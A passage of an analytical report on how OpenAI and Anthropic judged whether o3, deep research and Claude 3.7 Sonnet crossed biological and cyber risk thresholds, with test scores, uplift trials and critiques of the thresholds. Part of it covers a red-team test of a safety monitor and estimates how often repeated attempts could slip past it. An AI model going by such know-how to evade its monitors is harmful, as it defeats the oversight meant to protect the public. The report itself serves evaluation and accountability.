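In January, OpenAI had also said that it could tolerate a model that helps experts because they already know so much that the added risk is limited. It dropped that explanation in February and restored it in April. It did not restore the sentence about laboratory skills, which suggests that it no longer wanted to base its judgment on those skills.

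OpenAI may still have thought that laboratory work would stop most novices. In both later cards, it urged others to prepare for a world with drastically lower "informational barriers" to making biological threats, for example by guarding the necessary materials better. That advice makes most sense if models will soon make the information easy to get while the laboratory work stays hard. But OpenAI never gave this as its reason for placing the models below the threshold.

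The day before o3 came out, OpenAI published a rewritten framework in which it promised to disclose its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases. For o3's biological risk, it disclosed scores, a forecast and a conclusion, but not the preset scores that are supposed to show when a model may have crossed the threshold. Most of its competitors didn't publish theirs either. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found no clear threshold for any single biological test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In February, OpenAI had reported that deep research's hacking scores passed its mark for Medium and missed its mark for High, but it made no such comparison for biology.

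### What deep research could do

The two cards reported these results. "Without refusals" means an internal version that had not been through the usual safety training, or that OpenAI had trained to answer everything.

| Test | Deep research | o3 and o4-mini | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a threat | Over 20 percent on all five stages, without refusals | Over 20 percent on all five stages, without refusals | None reported |
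| Virology troubleshooting | 55 percent as released, 62 percent without refusals (both browsing) | Above the human average | Average 40 percent |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 27–28 percent as released | Below the median, except o3 browsing without refusals | Median 42 percent, consensus 54 percent |
| Tacit knowledge | 68 percent, or 72 percent with browsing | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus | 80th percentile 63 percent, consensus 80 percent |
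| BioLP-Bench | Above experts | Not reported | 38.4 percent |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 90 percent with browsing | Not reported | None reported |
| Novel threat design | None of 31 scenarios reached High | Not reported | Not applicable |

Several of the February results explain the phrase "on the cusp". o3-mini had reached OpenAI's mark on four of the five stages of the long-form questions, and deep research passed 20 percent on all five. A score of 20 percent may be better than it sounds because the questions require full written answers, but without a human score for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how good it is. On the virology questions, deep research without refusals scored 21 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, supplied these questions and had kept them off the internet, so a browsing model could find useful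 background but not the answers.

Deep research still scored below at least some of the human results on two tests. Its ProtocolQA score was only a few points above o3-mini's 23 percent and well below the median scientist's. It came much closer on the tacit-knowledge test, where, with browsing, it scored 9 points above the 80th-percentile expert and 8 points below the experts' consensus.

OpenAI also had biosecurity experts from the company Signature Science try to get deep research to design new biological threats. They found it clearly better than o1, which was good at collecting relevant knowledge, whereas deep research could connect separate sources and apply them in a new way. But it could not produce an answer that the experts considered both new and technically feasible. This was useful evidence because OpenAI's framework at the time rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop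 a novel threat. The test did not show how much the model could help novices.

For that question, OpenAI relied on a different group of experts, who looked at the test results and used the model for a limited time. They judged that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" by deep research to create biological threats. OpenAI did not report how many experts it asked or how they reached this view.

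The experts' judgment may not exactly match the threshold. OpenAI's framework defined a novice as someone with basic training in a relevant field, and the experts may have had a less prepared person in mind. "Fully enabled" can also be read in two ways. The framework required the model's help to be a meaningful improvement that *enables* the novice to create a threat. On a strict reading, a novice who gets much further than before but still fails has not been enabled, so the experts' judgment supports the verdict. On a looser reading, greatly improving the novice's chances would be enough, and the experts did not address that. OpenAI's own phrase, "meaningfully help novices", is closer to the looser reading.

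### The four tests that were left in April

OpenAI published results from four biological tests for o3 and o4-mini, compared with about ten for o3-mini. Some of the cuts made sense. The new framework counted help with novel threats only toward the Critical threshold, so the design scenarios were no longer relevant to the High threshold. o1 and o3-mini had already scored 86 percent on the test of hazardous knowledge, which left little room to measure improvement.

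OpenAI's decision to omit any expert judgment about novices is harder to defend, because the biological High threshold was now entirely about help to novices. OpenAI had also given the American and British government institutes early access to test the models' biological abilities. It summarized three private organizations' findings about other risks in the card, but included no biological findings from either institute. Ho and Berg noted that the biological section was much shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini.

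Of the four remaining tests, only ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test could still support a rating below High. OpenAI described the long-form questions as reaching saturation. On virology troubleshooting, even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, scored above the human average.

ProtocolQA had been the best evidence for the o3-mini verdict. The highest score on it rose from 28 percent in February to at least 42 percent in April, when the version of o3 that could browse and did not refuse was no longer below the median scientist. OpenAI had reason to be cautious about that score, because FutureHouse had published the original multiple-choice questions and a browsing model might find discussions of them. In February, however, browsing had changed deep research's score by only one point, which OpenAI took as a sign that such leaks mattered little.

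The version of o3 with browsing and without refusals would also be hard to dismiss as unrepresentative. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to estimate the most an attacker could get out of a model, using the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. This version fits that description better than any version that scored below the median.

It is also unclear how much failing ProtocolQA ruled out. The test uses published protocols with errors added, and Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. If so, a model could be poor at finding these errors and still be a useful guide. That objection seems right for people who copy a protocol down wrongly, but less so for a beginner who follows the correct protocol and still gets a bad result. That beginner needs help reasoning from the result back to the cause, which is roughly the skill the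 test measures.

On the tacit-knowledge test, all versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above the 80th-percentile expert and below the experts' consensus. Browsing added seven points to the released o3's score. By April, the experts' consensus was the only human standard that no model had reached on either test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Within a week of o3's release, SecureBio and its collaborators published the results of the Virology Capabilities Test, a finished version of the virology test OpenAI had been using. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

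Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Of the questions, 221 include an image. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties, while o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, o3 did better than 94 percent of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the median virologist, and it was released in February 2024, a year before OpenAI first described its models as on the cusp.

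OpenAI's card gives the average human score as 40 percent, nearly twice SecureBio's figure. The question format probably explains most of the difference. The virologists SecureBio tested had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which is harder than choosing one answer from a list, as OpenAI's models did.

Suppose a question lists five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly three times out of four. If her judgments are independent, she will get all five right only about 24 percent of the time. Someone marking the statements true or false at random would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for picking one answer out of five at random.

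The questions also differed slightly, because OpenAI used 350 from an early version of the test, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out. OpenAI did not describe how the 40 percent was obtained, so the differences in format and questions may not explain the whole gap. The 40 and 22.1 percent figures are not directly comparable, and o3's 43.8 percent should be compared only with the 22.1 percent. Compared with the 40 percent in OpenAI's card, o3 would seem barely ahead of the average person tested, but it scored about twice as high as specialists did in their own fields.

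This is strong evidence that o3 could give good advice about virology experiments, but weaker evidence that a novice could use that advice, since a person has to know a fair amount to get as far as a failed experiment and describe it well. SecureBio replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to that point, and that its questions cover the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but SecureBio had not tested it on novices. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, written by SecureBio's own staff, ranks trials with human participants above question tests of this kind.

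Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative about biological risk than the other published benchmarks. They still concluded that the tests AI companies were running did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the tests did show that the danger was plausible and hard to rule out.

### Falling short of the experts' consensus

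Only the comparison with expert consensus still supported OpenAI's verdict, and it was already doubtful for a threshold about novices, who could gain a great deal from a single good scientist. SecureBio's results show that consensus is a demanding standard. Its virology test counts as correct the answers that a few virologists agreed on. Virologists working alone averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own field, so they usually failed to fully match the consensus, despite an average of almost six years of research experience.

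AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) made a related objection to the companies' tests in general, arguing that their standards were becoming so high that actual virologists, who have the skills to cause serious harm, might count as "not concerning enough".

SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contain knowledge scattered among many specialists, so a model can come closer to the consensus than most individual specialists do. If that is right, a novice with a model has something like a panel of colleagues to consult, though it is less reliable than a real panel.

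Beating the consensus would have been a very bad sign, because OpenAI could then hardly have claimed that its models gave worse advice than specialists. But failing to beat it shows little, since a model could fail whether it was useless to a novice or as good as the best individual expert. None of the four tests in the April card measured how much a novice gains from the model, which is what the High threshold is about.

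OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have seen better evidence than the company published, and o3 may well have been below High. But the published scores fit a model just below the threshold about as well as they fit one just above it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes the same gap between strong scores and reassuring conclusions at other companies. OpenAI's forecast that its models would soon cross the threshold held up. In July 2025, the company treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology for the first time.

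### Safeguards ahead of the verdict

OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini more safeguards than its framework required for models below High. A High model requires a Safeguards Report, an internal document on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI noted that o3 and o4-mini did not trigger one. Once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, the framework required OpenAI only to start work on safeguards, but OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with new safeguards already running.

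The company filtered some harmful material from the training data and trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering harmless ones. It was also improving the classifiers that help it find accounts that break its rules. The main addition was an AI monitor that reasons about whether a conversation is biologically or chemically dangerous and can block the model's response.

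OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign. In about a thousand hours, the testers flagged 309 of them as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of those, or 98.7 percent.

OpenAI warned that this result did not cover attackers who try a new approach after being blocked, which is a large exception because a determined person would do that. If every new attempt had an independent 1.3 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance could be higher or lower for someone who learns from each failure. OpenAI said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with such people, but it published no figures on how quickly its staff would notice them. Ho and Berg observed that OpenAI also did not specify whether the red-teamers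 were experts in biology.

The figure soon circulated without the warning. Chow's TIME article about the virology test, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reported OpenAI's response that 98.7 percent of unsafe biological conversations in the campaign "were successfully flagged and blocked". The article did not mention adaptive attackers or that OpenAI had only simulated the blocking.

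Developers had good reason to act early. AI Frontiers estimated that building reliable safeguards can take months, because a developer has to decide what the model should refuse, create training data and test the filters across its products. A company that waits for proof of danger will have a dangerous model in public use while it builds the safeguards.

If o3 had in fact reached High, the safeguards would still have reduced the risk, because people using it through OpenAI's products would have had to get past its refusals and the monitor. The safeguards do not make the judgment that o3 was below High more likely to be right, since the threshold concerns what a model can do without them. Because the Safety Advisory Group judged o3 to be below High, it did not have to decide whether those protections were sufficient for a High model.

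## How did OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts change from o1 to o3?

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings started one level lower than its biological ones. In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity, the same as o1. On February 25, it rated deep research Medium, the first of its models to reach that level in this category. Two days later, OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and rated it Low. In April, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High, a less specific verdict because the new framework had no Medium level.

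Until April, the only test results OpenAI published to support these verdicts came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string called the flag. The table gives the percentage of challenges that each model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

| Model | High-school level | College level | Professional level | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61 | 21 | 21 | Low |
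| Deep research, without browsing | 82 | 55 | 47 | Medium |
| Deep research, with browsing | 92 | 91 | 70 | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 53 | 16 | 2 | Low |
| o4-mini, without browsing | 80 | 55 | 41 | Below High |
| o3, without browsing | 89 | 68 | 59 | Below High |

On a slightly older set of challenges, o1 had solved about 20 percent of the college-level ones. That estimate comes from OpenAI's remark that deep research scored nearly three times as high even without browsing.

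GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 2 percent at professional level, which suggests that size alone did not make a model good at hacking. OpenAI credited the gains of o3 and o4-mini to better use of tools and of long runs. If poor tool use had lowered the earlier scores of o1 and o3-mini, an attacker who built better software around those models might have got more out of them than OpenAI did. OpenAI had seen custom software built around existing models make code safer and prevent network intrusions, and attackers can build such software too.

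### What Low and Medium were supposed to mean

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined a Low model as one that gave attackers meaningful help only with non-programming work, such as translation, and could not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself. Its example for Medium was a model that more than halved the time an attacker needed. A model that wrote useful attack code but saved only a third of an attacker's time would fit neither description.

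In practice, OpenAI treated Low as meaning "not Medium". It said it rated o3-mini and GPT-4.5 Low because neither model advanced the real-world exploitation of software flaws enough to indicate Medium risk. This reading is easier to defend than the written definition, because o3-mini solved a fifth of the professional-level challenges and so could probably help attackers with more than translation.

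The Medium threshold also concerned the time a model might save people, but the model attempted the challenges alone, and OpenAI used its score as a stand-in for time saved. OpenAI could have timed experienced hackers with and without deep research, but it published no such trial. It also conceded that most existing challenges focus on discovering flaws. In 2023, it had written that the harm lay less in identifying a flaw than in building and using an attack on it.

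### Twelve attempts at each challenge

OpenAI's test set contained more than a hundred public challenges in website security, cryptography, reverse engineering and exploiting running programs. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels by the knowledge they required. Every college and professional challenge needed at least two linked steps and could not be solved by copying a textbook example. OpenAI did not use the high-school scores in its risk ratings.

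The model worked on a computer with standard security tools installed. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and used the best set of runs to calculate pass@12, the share of challenges a model solves at least once in 12 attempts.

Pass@12 can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If a model solves a challenge one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 12 attempts is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. It therefore has about a 72 percent chance of solving the challenge at least once. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred still has an 11 percent chance.

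Deep research with browsing solved professional-level challenges on 29.6 percent of single attempts. If all the challenges had been equally hard for it, it would have solved over 98 percent of them within 12 attempts (pass@12), but it solved 70 percent. So the model could solve some challenges quite reliably but failed at others even with repeated attempts.

Pass@12, which gives the model 12 attempts, is a reasonable measure for an attacker looking for a flaw in a program, who can run a copy of it and let the model fail in private as often as necessary. But it exaggerates what the model would do for someone who has already broken into a company's network, because that attacker may get only one attempt before setting off an alarm.

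### Answers on the web

People who solve public challenges often publish their solutions, and a model with a browser can look these up. OpenAI found many runs in which deep research had taken crucial steps, or the flag itself, from a published solution to the same challenge. This is called contamination, because the score partly measures the ability to look up answers.

OpenAI removed the runs in which deep research had found hints or flags and recalculated the scores. It used single attempts because some challenges no longer had 12 usable runs. The success rate fell from 29.6 to 17.7 percent at professional level, from 56.8 to 39 percent at college level, and from 62.9 to 59.1 percent at high-school level. The difference between deep research with and without browsing was then within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing had mainly helped the model find answers and had probably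 not improved its hacking ability.

If the model tended to find published solutions to challenges it could have solved anyway, discarding those runs made the 17.7 percent score too low. The test of the version without a browser avoids this problem because OpenAI did not have to discard any runs, and it led to the same conclusion.

Real attackers also look things up, and OpenAI's 2023 definition of Medium counted turning a known exploit into an attack among the key tasks. Reading about a technique and making it work on a new target shows skill, while copying a flag from a web page does not. OpenAI partly allowed for this by not treating reading about *different* challenges as contamination. Even with such research included, browsing did not noticeably help.

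Even with browsing turned off, the model may know some published answers from its training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists this among the known weaknesses of such challenges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI showed only no-browsing scores for o3 and o4-mini. Those scores could therefore be too high because of memorized solutions or too low because of weak elicitation, and nobody outside the company can tell which error was larger.

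### The simulated networks

When OpenAI rated deep research Medium, it explained why it did not think a high challenge score meant serious danger. A challenge player has one well-defined task, knows that a flaw exists, usually gets a hint and risks nothing by failing. A real attacker has to link several flaws over a long period, avoid the defenses and work out which of many weaknesses matter. OpenAI said it would build a cyber range to test whole operations.

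OpenAI reported the first results with o3 and o4-mini. One scenario imitated the network of a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine and had to move through several others to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The second scenario had only two machines, and OpenAI described it as closer to a skills test than to a realistic network. OpenAI included it because a model that could handle the retailer scenario should find it easier.

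OpenAI tested the models with three levels of help:

| Help given | Retailer network | Two-machine scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and a login key | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| A rough plan as well | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| Part of the code for a solution | o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly reliably | o3 and o4-mini succeeded reliably, and o1 and o3-mini could also succeed |

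For the first two levels, OpenAI counted a success in any of 12 attempts. With the code, it measured single attempts.

This test was better than the challenges at ruling out the ability to carry out whole operations. The retailer's network was weakly protected, including a server that required no login, and every step used a known kind of attack. A model that cannot get through such a network even with a plan is unlikely to automate operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, which the new definition of High required. The old definition covered models that could carry out an operation when given a detailed strategy. The runs with a rough plan came close to testing that ability too, and the models failed.

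OpenAI ran 30 trials at each level of help on the retailer network and 16 on the smaller one. This is enough to rule out frequent success but not occasional success. A model with a 5 percent chance of getting through the retailer network on each trial would fail all 30 about 21 percent of the time. OpenAI tested several versions of each model, so it is less likely to have missed such an ability. But even a small success rate matters for a threshold about scaling up attacks, because an attacker who aimed a model with a 5 percent success rate at 1,000 similar networks would expect about 50 break-ins if nobody was defending them.

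Some of the failures were also close. On the two-machine scenario, o4-mini passed all of OpenAI's intermediate milestones without help and failed only at the final exploit. On the retailer network, o3 and o4-mini did not get far alone. With a plan they got much further, but they could not take control of the web server until OpenAI supplied code. Earlier models did not always read that code properly. By April, the models mainly lacked the ability to work out the hardest step and could do much of the rest.

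### Tests by outsiders

Before o1's release, US AISI and UK AISI tested its hacking and biology capabilities, giving it ten attempts at each task. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional-level competitions. o1 solved 45 percent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

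Cybench also records how much competition time passed before the first human team solved each challenge. o1 solved all 12 challenges that a team had solved within 20 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken more than 75 minutes. These results show its limits more clearly than the percentage does, although competition time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private, which reduced the risk that o1 had seen the answers. It rated each task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to solve it. o1 solved 79 percent of the tasks suited to a technical person with no security background, such as a software engineer, and 36 percent of those suited to someone with one to three years in the field. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public, scored 90 and 46 percent. (The technical report's opening summary gives o1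 46 percent on the harder tasks, but its results section and US AISI and UK AISI's shorter *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36.) In planning and executing attacks, o1 completed no task above the easiest level, but the institute had too few suitable tasks to draw strong conclusions.

These results make it very unlikely that o1 was at High and suggest that releasing it added little to what attackers could already get elsewhere. They fit the literal definition of Low less well. A Low model cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with o1 solving 71 percent of the British institute's easiest tasks in exploiting flaws. The institutes did not rate o1 against OpenAI's levels, and the early version's trouble with tools may have lowered its scores here too.

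For o3 and o4-mini, the published outside evidence came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, while o4-mini solved 14 easy, 9 medium and no hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Four hard challenges are a small sample, since a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all four about 20 percent of the time. Pattern Labs' description of how o3 failed is more informative. The model sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. This would hurt its performance most in long operations, so it supports OpenAI's view that skill at short challenges does not easily carry over to them.

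In February, OpenAI had named evading defenses among the skills that ordinary challenges leave out. When Pattern Labs tested this skill separately, o3 succeeded 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 29 percent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. Avoiding detection, at least as an isolated skill, was therefore not what held o3 back. As with biology, OpenAI's system card included none of the government institutes' findings on the two models' hacking skills.

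### The missing score for High

OpenAI did not publish the Medium and High thresholds it applied to deep research's challenge scores, but the scores give some idea of where they were. o3-mini missed Medium with 21 percent at both college and professional level, while deep research without browsing reached it with 55 and 47 percent. Deep research with browsing scored 91 percent at college level and 70 percent at professional level but still missed High, even though OpenAI counted runs in which the model found answers online.

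o3's scores of 68 and 59 percent were lower than that, so the April verdict was consistent with the February one, provided that OpenAI kept the same mark. It gave no figure in April and wrote only that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. The new framework did not oblige OpenAI to publish such marks.

OpenAI relied less on the challenges as its models' scores rose. The o3-mini card gave challenge scores and a Low rating, but didn't warn that challenges differ from real attacks. The deep research card included that warning, and by then the score on professional-level challenges had more than doubled. Two months later, OpenAI based much of its argument that o3 was below High on results from the simulated networks.

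OpenAI's reasoning is mostly sound, although the timing looks convenient. The challenges were useful mainly for ruling out danger, so it made sense to look for a harder test once models began to pass them. OpenAI also announced the networks before it had any results from them, which is better than finding fault with a test after a model has passed it. The models failed the new test when OpenAI ran it.

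The simulated networks tested only part of the High threshold. A model could reach High by automating whole operations *or* by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. The networks tested whole operations, and OpenAI concluded from them that o3 did not pose a high "autonomous operations risk". But a model could be bad at navigating a network and still be good at finding flaws in software. The challenges were the closest tests of that ability that OpenAI published, and o3 had improved a great deal on them. The objection that real operations are long and messy has less force here, since someone can look for flaws in a copy of a program without entering anyone's network. OpenAI's remaining argument was that o3 had not succeeded "sufficiently", which it stated without giving a number.

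None of OpenAI's tests measured how much o3 helped a human attacker, although Pattern Labs offered a judgment on it. The April definition of High focused mainly on automation, so this omission did not clearly breach the framework. But OpenAI later said High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Under that reading, tests in which the model works alone do not cover an important way of reaching the threshold.

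OpenAI also did not publish a point at which it would stop discounting test results. In February, it could discount high challenge scores because real networks are more complicated. In April, it expected models to improve on its two simulated networks and was already building harder tests. If a later model solved both networks, OpenAI could correctly point out that they had no defenders, a limitation that the Frontier Model Forum also notes. Each of these objections is reasonable, but if OpenAI can always raise another, it can keep a model below High regardless of its scores.

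OpenAI could have prevented this by publishing a criterion in advance. For example, it could have said that a single unaided success on the retailer network would count as reaching High unless further tests showed otherwise. Instead, it left the decision to its Safety Advisory Group. There is a case for leaving room for judgment, since almost a year after o3's release the Forum still considered it unclear which combination of evidence should determine whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. But that uncertainty makes it more important for a company to explain its judgment.

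By March 2026, OpenAI had released a general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In April 2025, however, nobody outside the company could have said what result would lead it to apply those safeguards.

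## Why did Anthropic keep Claude 3.7 Sonnet below its weapons threshold?

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer immediately or reason at length first in its extended thinking mode. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the model as "sufficiently far away" from the weapons threshold to stay under ASL-2, the company's ordinary safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3.

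Both statements can be true if a single new model can cover the remaining distance, but "far" then means something like a few months of progress. The word mattered because Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a narrow margin should have counted against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How the company decided

Anthropic tested six versions of the model during training: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the finished model. It ran them with and without extended thinking where it could. Some versions did better on weapons tests and others on hacking, so the internal report gave the highest score any version reached. That was cautious, but the public card mostly gives the finished model's scores, so the executives who made the decision may have seen higher scores than the public did.

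Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report on what the model could do, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized. Normally that happens once, but this time the first results showed "complex patterns", and the two teams went through several rounds of revision and criticism. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision.

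Anthropic had a second team look for flaws in the first team's argument. This is a real check, and OpenAI described nothing as specific for o3-mini or deep research. But both teams work for Anthropic, which published neither the report nor the second team's criticism, so outsiders can't tell whether the second team ended up agreeing. The American and British government institutes tested the model before release, and Anthropic gave them and METR a copy of the report for feedback. Anthropic used the institutes' analysis in its decision but published none of their findings.

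The published evidence is also almost entirely about biology, although the threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the two institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level results because the details are sensitive.

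### Six biological tests

Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, but unlike OpenAI, it gave a threshold or at least a criterion for each of its six biological tests.

| Test | What it measures | Anthropic's line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | How much the model improves people's written plans for obtaining a biological weapon | Uplift of up to 2.8 times is acceptable, and an average score of 80 percent indicates ASL-3 | About 2.1 times, with averages of 50 and 57 percent |
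| Expert probing | How much dangerous help specialists can get from the model in three days | No number, only the experts' judgment | Critical errors remained |
| Long-form virology | Whether the model can complete 13 linked tasks by itself, using tools | Below 50 percent rules out ASL-3, above 80 percent indicates it | 69.7 percent |
| Virology troubleshooting | Whether the model can solve laboratory problems, many shown in images | Consistently at expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
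| Knowledge questions | How well the model answers 33 questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Laboratory skills, by multiple choice | At or above human level on all four parts | Saturated |

Three of the six tests could not help show that the model was below the threshold. On LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on all four parts than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), even though Anthropic gave it no search or DNA software. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out ASL-3. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, noticed that in its next system card Anthropic described its newer models as below the LAB-Bench threshold without mentioning that it had called the test invalid.

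The virology questions came from SecureBio's test and used the same demanding format that its virologists had faced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had both passed the human baseline. Anthropic's own standard was stricter because it required expert-level performance in every subfield. The consulting firm Deloitte had helped Anthropic test human experts on some of the questions. The experts did well only within their own specialties, so a model that met the standard would have broader expertise than any one of them. Anthropic did not report the scores by subfield or say whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had met the standard.

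On the long-form virology tasks, which SecureBio and Deloitte helped to develop, the model scored 69.7 percent, about two-thirds of the way from the lower line to the upper one. Anthropic called the result inconclusive in both directions. Anthropic had to show that the model was below the threshold, so this result did not help its case, and it needed stronger evidence from the other tests.

### The planning trial

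The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The participants were Anthropic employees and outsiders supplied by Sepal AI, a data company. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists Anthropic as the only one with a trial of this kind.

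The outside participants averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it. Employees averaged 27 percent without it and 57 percent with it, and one employee who used the model scored 91 percent. In both groups, people with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it.

Anthropic could judge these results by the average scores or by the ratio between the two groups' scores, and it stressed the ratio. Before the trial, it had decided that an average of 80 percent in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3, and that scores below 50 percent would suggest several key steps were wrong. The two averages, 50 and 57 percent, fall between those marks, close to the lower one. For the ratio, Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The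 measured uplift of 2.1 times was within the acceptable range.

Anthropic checked that the finished model's scores on the automated tests were in the same range as those of the version used in the trial, rather than repeating the trial with the finished model. That seems reasonable given what a trial costs, but it relies on the automated tests to detect differences that matter to a person writing a plan.

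### What 2.8 and 5 times would require

Multiplying the control groups' scores by the two ratios shows what average a group with the model would have needed, in percent:

| Control group | Score without the model | Score with it | Needed for 2.8 times | Needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside participants | 24 | 50 | 67 | 120 |
| Employees | 27 | 57 | 76 | 135 |

If 100 percent is the highest possible score, neither group's uplift could have reached the upper line. Even a model that gave every participant a perfect plan would have produced an uplift of only 4.2 times for the outsiders and 3.7 times for the employees.

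Ho and Berg noticed the problem in the system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4, which used the same upper line. They calculated that with a baseline of about 25 percent, 5 times the baseline would be a score of 125 percent. They allowed that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic had not given the score range, published the rubric, or explained where the lines came from. Stein-Perlman, also writing about the Opus 4 card, called the thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd".

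Anthropic had worked out these ratios for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment, tacit knowledge and persistence. It reasoned that using them as limits for a written trial would be conservative, because a written trial leaves out those obstacles and the same uplift on paper should mean less uplift in reality.

The two trials probably do not measure the same thing, which weakens that argument. A real-world trial would naturally count successes. If 2 groups in 100 succeeded without a model and 10 in 100 succeeded with it, the uplift would be 5 times. The written trial gives partial credit, and people with only the internet already earn about a quarter of the points. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, an uplift of 5 times is impossible once the control group scores above 20 percent, and even 2.8 times is impossible above 36 percent. A more skilled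 control group could therefore make the threshold impossible to reach, even if the model stayed the same.

A small ratio between scores can also correspond to a much larger ratio between chances of success. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must be right, and a person's average score is their chance of getting each one right. Someone who scores 24 percent would have a 0.08 percent chance of getting the whole plan right, and someone who scores 50 percent would have about a 3 percent chance. Their chances differ by a factor of 39, although their scores differ by a factor of only 2.1. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and the missing laboratory obstacles have the opposite effect, so the published results don't show whether Anthropic's lines were too strict or too lax.

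To show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safely below the threshold, Anthropic relied on the lower line, which a model could reach, rather than the upper line, which was impossible to reach. An average of 67 percent from the outsiders would have reached the lower line.

The measured uplift of 2.1 times may not have been reliably below the line of 2.8. Anthropic did not report how many people took part, but in the trial for its next models, each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute. Scores with the model varied a lot, and Anthropic gave them as 50 ± 21 and 57 ± 20 percent. If each group had nine people and those margins are standard deviations, a rough 95 percent range for the uplift would be 1.4 to 3.0 times for the outsiders and 1.5 to 2.9 times for the employees, so both ranges extend past the line. Pooling the two trials would narrow the range to about 1.7 to 2.7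 times, with the upper end just below the line.

### What was left to support the verdict

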